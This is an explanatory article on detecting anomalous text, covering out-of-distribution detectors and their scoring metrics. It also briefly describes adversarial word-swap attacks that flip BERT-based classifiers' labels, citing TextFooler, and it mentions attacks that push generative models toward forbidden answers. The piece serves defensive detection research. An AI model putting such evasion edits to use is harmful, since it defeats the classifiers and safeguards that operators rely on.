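# Finding anomalous text with out-of-distribution and adversarial-attack detectors: how they work, what they cost and what they miss

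## What counts as anomalous text, and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection means finding the items in a large body of data that differ from what is normal. Researchers have built two families of tools to do this for text. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flag text unlike the text a model learned from, while adversarial-attack detectors flag text that someone has written or altered to make a model err. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical use, in which the detector runs alongside a document classifier and sends doubtful documents to a person, while the rest go through automatically.

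Suppose a company has trained a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text positive or negative, on film reviews. The classifier then receives a restaurant review, a tax form, and a film review in which somebody has swapped three words to flip the classifier's label. It will label all three. The company would surely want a warning about the tax form and the doctored film review. It is less clear whether the restaurant review needs one, and researchers disagree.

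### Why a classifier labels everything it gets

A deep text classifier works in stages. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the layers of a neural network, which produce an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents the text. A last layer turns the embedding into one number per label, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities,

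$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label with the highest probability becomes the verdict. With a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" comes out at 95%. Because of the exponential, modest changes in the logits matter a good deal: lower the 2 to 0 and the 95% drops to 73%.

This procedure has no option for "neither". The probabilities add up to 100% over the known labels, so with two labels the higher one is always at least 50%, whatever the text. It can be much higher even for nonsense. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Topic classifiers have the same problem when new topics appear in the news. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) point out in *A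 Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* that journalists began writing about COVID-19 only after the outbreak of December 2019. A classifier trained on older data has to assign those articles to one of its old topics.

The design assumes that the texts a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world assumption. When it fails, high confidence is little evidence that the model is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that is then given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, because training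 only required it to learn features that distinguish the two.

### Which texts count as anomalous

In-distribution text comes from the same source as the data used to build the model or its detector. For the film classifier, that means new reviews from the same website. OOD text comes from a different source or is of a different kind.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides OOD text into two kinds by splitting the features of a text $x$ into two groups. Semantic features, $\phi_s(x)$, bear on the label, such as the words "best" and "beautifully" in a review. Background features, $\phi_b(x)$, do not bear on the label, such as whether the text mentions a movie or a book, or how formal it is. The paper treats the groups as independent, so that $p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$. This is a simplification, since "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but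 a complaint about a kitchen, but it makes the two kinds of shift easy to define. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$, typically because some texts belong to a category absent from the training data, and a background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$.

The restaurant review is a background shift. People praise dinners and films in much the same words, and both labels still apply. The tax form is a semantic shift, since it is neither positive nor negative, and its background differs too. Tests often use crude pairs like this one, in which a classifier built for one task gets texts meant for another. Users of a real system usually know what it is for, so a more realistic semantic shift is a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant.

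Flagging the restaurant review is a nuisance if the classifier can label it correctly anyway. In the 2021 paper's experiments, a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained on IMDB film reviews correctly labelled 95.4% of Yelp business reviews, against 95.5% of unseen film reviews. Some authors therefore don't count the restaurant review as anomalous. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, treats inputs with only a background shift as in-distribution and keeps "OOD" for semantic shift. Lang and colleagues also concentrate on semantic shift.

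But in the same experiments, another classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the sentence pairs came from a different collection. Someone who screens a large pile of text for oddities, with no classifier to protect, may also care about a change of source for its own sake. The broad definition suits these purposes better because it includes both kinds of shift. Under it, the restaurant review is OOD.

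"Near-OOD" and "far-OOD" describe how closely OOD text resembles the in-distribution text, and their usage is even looser. Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on headlines from seven HuffPost news categories. They counted headlines from the remaining categories and tweets on similar topics as near-OOD, reviews of films and businesses as far-OOD, and texts in other languages as "distinct-OOD". They sorted the collections by human intuition about topic, task and correctness of the sentences, not by any statistic. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines the terms more strictly. Near-OOD data differ from the in-distribution data only by a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have an obvious change of domain. The restaurant review fits neither definition because it has only a background shift.

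Some papers have tried to measure how close out-of-distribution (OOD) data is to the known classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the estimated probability that a group of classifiers will confuse outside images with a known class, and separates near from far at a fixed value. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds "adjacent" OOD for cases even closer than near-OOD, such as the same face with a different expression. A good result on "near-OOD" data may therefore mean different things in different papers, so it helps to check which texts a detector had to tell apart.

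Text is adversarial because of its purpose, whatever its source. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define an adversarial example as a change that fools the model while staying within certain constraints. Depending on the attack, these may concern meaning, grammar, the amount of text altered, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" reverses the verdict of a classifier built on BERT, another pretrained language model.

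In another example from Morris and colleagues, an automatic attack called TextFooler swapped three words, turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's verdict changed from positive to negative. A human reader would presumably also call the second version negative, so the classifier hasn't really made a mistake, and they list the example as a breach of the constraint on meaning. Catching it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch the "films" example.

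Someone attacking a large language model that writes free text often wants something other than a wrong label, such as an answer the developer has forbidden. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore separates attacks on predictive systems from attacks on generative ones. The term "adversarial text" covers both.

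Anomalous text here covers both OOD and adversarial text. The two overlap when a clumsy attack produces text unlike anything in the training data, but a more careful attack can produce what looks like an ordinary review. Li and colleagues use "anomaly" differently, for any input far from the other data points, including rare examples from the training distribution. A film review in rhyming couplets would be an anomaly in their sense even though it is in-distribution.

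### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Detectors of both families generally work in the same way. The detector gives each text a number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off, the threshold. A strict threshold lets anomalies through and a lax one flags innocent texts. Take ten invented scores for the film classifier's morning post, where a higher score means "more anomalous":

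| Text | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Film review A | normal | 0.05 |
| Film review B | normal | 0.10 |
| Film review with three swapped words | anomalous | 0.15 |
| Film review C | normal | 0.20 |
| Film review D | normal | 0.35 |
| Film review E | normal | 0.60 |
| Restaurant review | anomalous | 0.65 |
| Hotel review | anomalous | 0.70 |
| Recipe | anomalous | 0.85 |
| Tax form | anomalous | 0.95 |

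The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal texts flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous text scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Five anomalous and five normal texts make 25 pairs. The tax form, the recipe, the hotel review and the restaurant review each outscore all five normal texts, for 20 wins. The doctored review outscores only A and B, which brings the total to 22 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 88%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

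The second measure fixes the threshold first. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, define the false alarm rate at 95% recall as the probability that an in-distribution text raises an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD texts. With only five anomalies, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to come down to 0.15, the score of the doctored review. At that level film reviews C, D and E also set off the alarm. Three normal texts out of five is a false alarm rate of 60%. (A detector that guessed would score about 95% on a large sample.)

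So the same ten scores give an AUROC that looks respectable and a false alarm rate that looks terrible, mostly because of one hard anomaly. It is ranked wrongly in only three of the 25 pairs behind the AUROC, but catching it means lowering the threshold for every text, which raises the false alarm rate.

Papers differ over which class the 95% refers to. Lang and colleagues treat in-distribution texts as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD texts that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of *normal* texts. On the ten scores, the threshold must now be just above 0.60 for all five film reviews to pass, and the doctored review is the only anomalous text that passes with them. The same detector therefore gets 20% on the same texts instead of 60%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*,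 found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies which cite one another switch between them without comment. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

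AUROC can also mislead, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a detector in use runs at only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an established detector for image classifiers, on photographs of house numbers, using a classifier trained on pictures of animals and vehicles. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of the normal images, it missed 51% of the house numbers. Even a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms for every million normal texts screened.

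They also object to picking a new threshold for each test collection, because a working system needs one threshold, which its operators must choose before they know what the anomalies look like. Costache and colleagues similarly argue that a sensible threshold for text is hard to set, because without prior knowledge nobody can estimate what share of incoming texts will belong to unknown classes.

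### Two senses of "small"

A common complaint, that these detectors miss small differences, conflates small edits with small statistical shifts. A small edit changes few words of a text. After a small statistical shift, the old and new distributions of text still largely overlap, so most of the new texts could just as well have been old ones.

In one test in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the in-distribution texts were sentence pairs from MNLI, a collection for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The altered versions had "and true is true" added to the end of the second sentence in each pair. The paper estimates how separable the two sets are with an oracle detector, a classifier trained on examples of the anomalies it will be tested on. This one looked only at which words occurred. It trained on 80% of the texts and reached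 an AUROC of 99.8% on the rest.

That is unsurprising, since people rarely write "and true is true". The paper still discusses this case under "small shifts", in which the distributions largely overlap, because detectors without the oracle's advance knowledge did poorly on it. But the oracle's result suggests that the two sets of texts barely overlap, even though the edit is small.

If half of the film classifier's training reviews were of comedies and the share rose to 60% next month, with nothing else different, no single review would look odd. The best a detector could do, text by text, is give comedies the higher score. In random pairs of one new review and one training review, only the new one would be a comedy 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), and the two would tie half the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 55%. No detector that scores reviews one at a time could do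 better, because the new reviews overlap so much with the training data. Over a thousand reviews, however, the change would be easy to detect, because about 600 would be comedies instead of the 500 expected from the old mix, a gap of more than six standard deviations.

Some changes are probably small in both senses. The same paper tested film reviews that annotators had changed as little as possible to reverse the sentiment, and the oracle scored only 77.5%. A detector could still beat that score, because a richer model might find patterns that lists of words leave out. On a set of news topics, an ordinary detector that had seen no anomalies reached 78.9%, while the same kind of oracle reached 72.0%. So although a high oracle score proves that two sets of texts can be separated, they may still be separable when the score is low.

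## Detectors that read a classifier's confidence

When the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of only 55%, the review may be unusual. The detectors that need the least computation use this signal. They calculate their score from the logits, which the classifier already computes to choose a label.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest version, maximum softmax probability. The detector converts the logits to probabilities, keeps the largest one, and flags the text if that probability is too low. Subtracting it from one makes a higher score mean "more anomalous":

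$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

A review that the classifier labels with 95% confidence scores 0.05, and one at 73% scores 0.27.

A detector can use a classifier's confidence even when it isn't accurate, as long as real inputs tend to get higher values than anomalous ones. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise was usually even more confident about real digits, and the AUROC on that test was 90%.

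Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on text varied a lot, and their networks were tiny by current standards. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. Topic classifiers reached 95% on twelve Reuters news topics held out of training, but only 75% on five held-out newsgroups. The lowest AUROC, 61%, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested on weblogs, where its average confidence was 93%.

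### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 2 and −1 give 95%, and so do logits of 12 and 9. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}.$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature, which can be set to 1. The sum is then the denominator of the softmax formula, and the energy is slightly below the negative of the largest logit. The detector flags texts with energy above a threshold as anomalous. The operator sets this threshold using only normal texts, so that most of them, say 95%, pass.

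The two scores can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Suppose the film classifier receives a lukewarm film review and a tax form, and produces these invented logits:

| | Lukewarm film review | Tax form |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (positive, negative) | 6, 5 | 2, −1 |
| Largest softmax probability | 73% | 95% |
| Softmax score | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Energy | −6.31 | −2.05 |

By softmax the review is the odder text, because its two labels are nearly tied. By energy it is the tax form, because neither label gets much support. A short identity connects the two scores. With $T = 1$,

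$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k.$$

For the review this is −6.31 + 6 = −0.31, and for the tax form −2.05 + 2 = −0.05. Adding the largest logit removes nearly all of the difference between the two energies. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on two real images, one similar to the classifier's training data and one unlike it. The softmax probabilities were 1.00 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

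We can't tell from the logits alone which ranking is right. If the tax form had produced 6 and 5 and the review 2 and −1, the energy score would have ranked them wrongly. Liu and colleagues argue that this should be the rarer case, because training pushes down the energy of the correct label on normal data. This is only a tendency, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 10.

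The tendency mostly held in their experiments. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested it on six other image collections. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, softmax missed an average of 51% of the images from the other collections, and energy missed 33%. Energy's average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 91.9% compared with 90.9% for softmax, and it was lower on two of the six collections, which contained pictures of textures and house numbers.

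A third score uses gradients, which measure how much a quantity would change if the network's weights changed slightly. The quantity here is the distance between the softmax probabilities and an even split over all labels. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found that the gradients tend to be larger for normal inputs, and that the last layer's weights are enough. For that layer the total size of the gradients reduces, at temperature 1, to

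$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |1 - K p_j|\Big),$$

where $h$ is the embedding and $K$ the number of labels. The first bracket measures the size of the embedding and the second how lopsided the probabilities are. In the example above, the second bracket is 0.92 for the review and 1.81 for the tax form, so this score would side with energy only if the review's embedding were about twice as large. On a large image benchmark the method missed 55% of foreign images on average, against 71% for energy. Baran and colleagues found no comparable gain over energy when they tried it on text.

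### Why a background shift can leave confidence unchanged

All three scores start from a classifier that learned to separate labels. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* shows what follows when a text differs only in its background features $\phi_b$ and not in the semantic features $\phi_s$ that bear on the label. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $y$ given text $x$ is

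$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y \mid x) &\propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y) \\
&= p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \\
&\propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line assumes that background and semantic features are independent within each label. The third assumes that the background is independent of the label, so the factor $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%.

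Take a classifier with two equally common labels. Say "superb" occurs in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and "film" in half of each. For a review with both words, the probability of "positive" is

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.08 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 80\%.$$

If we replace "film" with "menu", which occurs in one review in a thousand under either label, each 0.5 that stood for "film" becomes 0.001. The combination of words is now 500 times rarer, but the classifier's confidence is still 80%.

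This classifier is perfectly calibrated (when it is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time), so better calibration can't help. The paper confirms this with a simulation in which the best possible classifier can be derived mathematically, which rules out estimation error. The data are two clouds of points in a 200-dimensional space, where some dimensions are semantic and the rest are background. The best classifier gives every background dimension a weight of zero, so its confidence can't detect a shift in the background, however large.

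Real text partly breaks the assumptions. If horror films get bad reviews more often than dramas, genre helps predict the label and stays in the formula. Classifiers also pick up features they don't strictly need. On the shift from film reviews to Yelp business reviews, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 67%, which is poor but better than guessing. A larger classifier did much better on the same pair, and the paper speculates that it had learned some background features.

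The derivation covers only $p(y \mid x)$, but energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which a change of background could in principle affect. This doesn't seem to help much in practice, since Baran and colleagues found that energy did only as well as softmax or slightly worse on background shifts. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a paper on image classifiers trained on a single domain, offers a likely reason. Training compresses the embeddings into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. The logits come from the embedding, so no score computed from them can recover information the embedding has lost.

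### "Which label?" and "is this from elsewhere?"

Li and colleagues argue that confidence is a flawed signal even for semantic shifts, such as new topics, because it measures uncertainty about which known label fits rather than whether the text came from a different distribution. Confidence scores work to some extent because classifiers are often less certain about text from a different distribution, but a classifier can also be uncertain about text from its training distribution or confident about text from outside it.

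Normal inputs can also produce low confidence when they are ambiguous. A film review that praises the acting but criticizes the script belongs to the training distribution, yet it could reasonably be labeled positive or negative. Li and colleagues tested this on photographs that show several objects, so that more than one label is correct. They measured how well confidence separated these photographs from pictures in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a collection of classes the classifiers had never seen. The AUROC was only about 60%, because the normal photographs produced low confidence too.

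A classifier can also be confident about foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled them trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those of real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Large networks had the same problem. Across 14 image classifiers and three foreign collections, softmax missed 66.5% of foreign images on average when 95% of normal images passed, and energy and two similar scores missed over 60%.

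They argue that a different formula won't fix this, because the problem is in what the classifier learned. If the classifier maps dogs and trucks to similar embeddings, every score computed from those embeddings will have trouble separating them.

Stronger models reduce the problem. Softmax missed 83% of the foreign images from *ImageNet-OOD* with a small network, but 56% with the largest one tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. Even with that network, a linear classifier trained on those same anomalies had an error of more than 5%, measured as 100% minus its AUROC. A non-linear classifier might do better, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this error irreducible for any detector that reads the same embeddings.

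### The test on sentence pairs

Li and colleagues' one text experiment used a public version of the pretrained language model BART that had been trained on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs called MNLI above. The pairs come from many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversation. The model labels the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither, and it was right on 96.3% of normal test pairs.

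The foreign pairs came from two other collections. SNLI poses the same task, but all of its material comes from image captions. QNLI is adapted from a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of MultiNLI pairs as normal, then counted how many foreign pairs it also accepted:

| Score | SNLI pairs accepted | QNLI pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.6% | 82.6% |
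| Largest logit | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| Entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) | 95.7% | 82.7% |
| Energy | 95.0% | 88.3% |

A detector that guessed would accept 95% of all pairs, so the four scores were useless on SNLI. On QNLI they caught between 12% and 17% of the foreign pairs while flagging 5% of the normal ones, which is better than guessing but of little practical use. (The paper's main text gives a QNLI acceptance rate above 92%, which doesn't match these figures from its appendix.) Energy did worse than softmax here, although it had done very well on Liu and colleagues' images.

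The SNLI result counts less against these detectors than it appears to. SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI and differs mostly in background, the kind of shift on which the cancellation argument predicts failure. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI still labelled 80.4% of SNLI pairs correctly, against 84.8% of MultiNLI pairs. An operator who only wants correct labels might therefore accept letting most SNLI pairs through. QNLI is better evidence for Li and colleagues' claim because its question-and-answer material is further from what BART had learned to judge, but that result covers only one model and one dataset.

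Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, adds a test on an unseen topic, using RoBERTa classifiers trained to sort newsgroup posts with one group held out. When the missing group was about Mac hardware, every detector fitted only to normal posts scored an AUROC between 51% and 60%. An oracle fitted with examples of the missing group reached 88.2%. The detectors used the classifier's embeddings, or how those embeddings changed when parts of the network were switched off, so the weakness isn't limited to confidence scores. Much of the information needed to detect the missing group was present, but normal posts alone don't show which differences matter.

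Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can look like this kind of failure. One detector scored 32.6% on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing, because the training data still included the class that was meant to be foreign. After that class was removed and the model was retrained, the score rose to 91.1%.

### The case for confidence scores

Confidence scores take almost no extra compute. The classifier has already produced the logits, and softmax or energy adds only one exponential per label. Neither requires a second model or stored training data. Gradient-norm scoring takes only slightly more compute, because it can use the formula for the last layer's gradient.

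More elaborate methods are often not worth their extra complexity. *ImageNet-OOD* compared nine detectors on six datasets and 13 network designs, and concluded that many modern ones bring no practical benefit for spotting new classes or likely errors. Even Li and colleagues, who criticize all detectors built on ordinary classifiers, write that simple approaches such as maximum softmax probability tend to match the state of the art. Their criticism therefore gives no reason to prefer one detector of this kind over another.

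Confidence scores have an advantage in detecting semantic shift, such as new topics, because the background cancels out. A change in style or source is then less likely to cause a false alarm. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, softmax confidence beat a language model's perplexity on both pairs of datasets with a semantic shift.

Confidence also helps to find the classifier's own mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to separate correct from incorrect predictions on normal texts, with an AUROC of 82% for film reviews and about 90% for news and newsgroup topics. If a mixed review triggers an alarm, that is a false alarm for someone looking for out-of-distribution text, but useful to someone who wants a person to check doubtful labels.

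### What ensembles add

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities gives a steadier confidence score, and their disagreements carry extra information. If $\Theta$ stands for the weights of a randomly chosen member and $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + \mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta).$$

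The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty in each member's predictions and reflects ambiguity in the text. The second part, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the members' predictions differ and reflects what could not be determined from the data.

If two ensemble members both give a mixed review a 50% probability of being "positive", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member gives a tax form 90% for "positive" and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits are epistemic because they come from the members' disagreement. The averaged confidence is the same for both texts, while the epistemic part differs. Ensembles therefore address the problem of ambiguous normal inputs, but they require running several classifiers instead of one.

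Li and colleagues object that the members still disagree only about labels. The more normal training data there is, the less the members can disagree about, and in the limit of infinite data they would agree on every input, including the tax form. The tax form would still be foreign to a film classifier, so disagreement can't be a measure of foreignness.

They illustrated the argument with an image classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept one network's features fixed and estimated a range of plausible weights for a final layer on top, instead of training many networks. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection of out-of-distribution images got worse, until it approached that of a single ordinary classifier.

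The experiment covers only the last layer and only images. Members of a full ensemble can also differ in their embeddings, and may keep disagreeing about foreign texts with any realistic amount of data. Training them on examples of anomalies would encourage this disagreement, but Li and colleagues doubt that what a model learns from one kind of anomaly carries over to others.

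## Detectors that measure distance between embeddings

The film classifier reduces an embedding of several hundred numbers to two logits, which may discard much of the information that could identify a tax form as anomalous. Distance-based detectors therefore use the embedding itself. They record where the embeddings of normal texts lie and give a new text a higher score the farther its embedding is from them. They don't need a classifier, because any model that turns text into embeddings will do.

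### Mahalanobis distance

Measuring a text's straight-line distance from the average embedding of the normal texts is the obvious approach, but it can misjudge which texts are unusual because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the normal texts are film reviews, and their embeddings have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A review that differs from the average by 10 in the first number is only one standard deviation away, which is common. A tax form that differs by 5 in the second number is five standard deviations away, which would be extremely rare for a review. Straight-line distance still ranks the review as more unusual than the tax form.

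Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation in standard deviations instead. The review then has a squared distance of (10/10)² = 1, and the tax form has (5/1)² = 25. In real embeddings the numbers are also correlated, so the detector fits a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. If the normal texts have labels, it also fits one mean $\mu_c$ per label $c$ and uses the closest:

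$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

where $h$ is the embedding of text $x$. Without labels there is a single mean.

The rescaling can improve detection a great deal. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 73% for straight-line distance and 94% for Mahalanobis distance on embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones.

Mahalanobis distance can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted covariances to an image classifier's embeddings, then gradually replaced them with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into straight-line distance. Detection improved with each step, even though the fitted covariances described the normal images better. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in the directions where normal data hardly vary. This helps if anomalies stand out in those directions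 but hurts if they stand out in others.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Mahalanobis distance works best if the normal embeddings form one compact cluster per label. If the training reviews are unlabelled, and half cover comedies and half cover war films, their embeddings may form two clusters with the single mean in the empty space between them. A text whose embedding fell near that mean would get a distance near zero, although it resembles nothing in the training data.

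Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by comparing the new text with individual training texts:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training embedding. The text between the two clouds has no close neighbours, so it gets a high score. With $k = 1$, a single tax form that slipped into the training data would make every similar form look normal. A somewhat larger $k$ guards against this, and Xiao and Fan (2026), in *Text-ADBench*, use 3. The drawback is that the detector has to keep the training embeddings and search them for every new text, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and one matrix.

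### How a clear difference gets diluted

Both distances add up deviations over every direction of the embedding, including the many unrelated to a given anomaly. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, as in the common version of RoBERTa, and every direction has a variance of 1 after the Mahalanobis rescaling. Suppose also that an anomalous text deviates by 3 standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in the other 767.

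A detector given the direction would use only that one number. The difference in that number between an anomalous text and a normal one would average 3, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If the values are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 98%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

A detector that doesn't know the direction has to add up all 768 squared deviations. For normal texts the sum averages 768, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39$. The anomaly adds only 3² = 9 to the average, so

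$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{39.2^2 + 39.6^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.16) \approx 56\%.$$

If the detector could narrow its search to 32 directions that included the right one, its AUROC would be about 76%. With all 768 directions, the shift would have to be almost 10 standard deviations for the AUROC to reach 95%.

Differences spread over many directions are much easier to detect. If a text deviates by half a standard deviation in every direction, its squared distance rises by 768 × 0.25 = 192, which gives an AUROC of 99.9%. A tax form probably differs from a film review in hundreds of small ways, so distance detectors should detect it easily, but a film review with one odd feature is hard to detect.

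Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 embeddings of harmless instructions, in 1,024 dimensions, lay from their mean. The distances closely followed the distribution that the calculation above assumes, and 90% of the texts lay in a thin shell around the mean. In 768 dimensions, the shell would have a radius of about 27.7, give or take 0.7, and the anomalous text above would lie within it, at about 27.9.

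### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues measured how much performance detectors lose in this way, though only with images. Using four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they tested Mahalanobis distance on three collections of out-of-distribution images and split its error (100% minus the AUROC) by cause.

Some of the error arises because the classifier gives normal and foreign images nearly the same embeddings. A linear oracle trained on examples of both was used to estimate this share, and its remaining errors were counted as the error from "indistinguishable features". In a small demonstration, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same embeddings as cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

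Another share of the error comes from dilution by what they call "irrelevant features". They found the main directions of variation in the normal and foreign embeddings combined, and kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so their embeddings did contain the information, but measuring distance over all directions had obscured it.

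An operator can't choose the directions this way, because doing so requires examples of the anomalies. No single choice works for all anomalies, either. The 32 directions chosen to detect the unseen classes in *ImageNet-OOD* made detection worse on pictures of textures and on wildlife photographs.

Text seems to have the same problem, since in Balachandran's test on newsgroup posts the oracle did far better than every detector fitted only to normal posts.

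Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to remove irrelevant directions without seeing any anomalies. It subtracts a second distance, $d_0^2$, measured from a single mean with a covariance fitted to all the training texts regardless of label:

$$d^2_{\text{rel}}(x) = d^2(x) - d_0^2(x).$$

In a direction where all labels have the same mean, the two terms are equal and cancel. Only the directions that separate the labels remain, and $K$ labels have at most $K - 1$ of these. For the film classifier, that leaves one direction out of 768. The subtraction removes almost all of the noise, along with any anomaly that shows up in the other 767. A restaurant review that praises the food in the same words people use to praise films would probably look normal again, as it does when judged by a confidence score.

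On *ImageNet-OOD*, Li and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance helped with the ResNets, an older type of image network, but made little difference or did harm with the other networks.

Both kinds of error shrink as models get larger, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve image models of different sizes and training methods on *ImageNet-OOD* and found that the oracle's error fell very gradually with size. The best of six detectors also performed worse than the oracle at every size, and picking the right directions would again have closed much of the gap. The exact rates can't be assumed to hold for language models, which learn from different data with a different objective.

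### Attention pooling

Text requires an extra step that can lose information. A language model produces an embedding for every token, and the detector has to combine them into one, usually by taking the mean. This can hide a difference completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented texts of two tokens. Normal texts have one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text has a mean near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the means can separate the two groups.

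AP-OOD replaces the mean with a weighted average. For a text with token embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_S$ and a learned vector $w$, the weight of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w \cdot t_j}},$$

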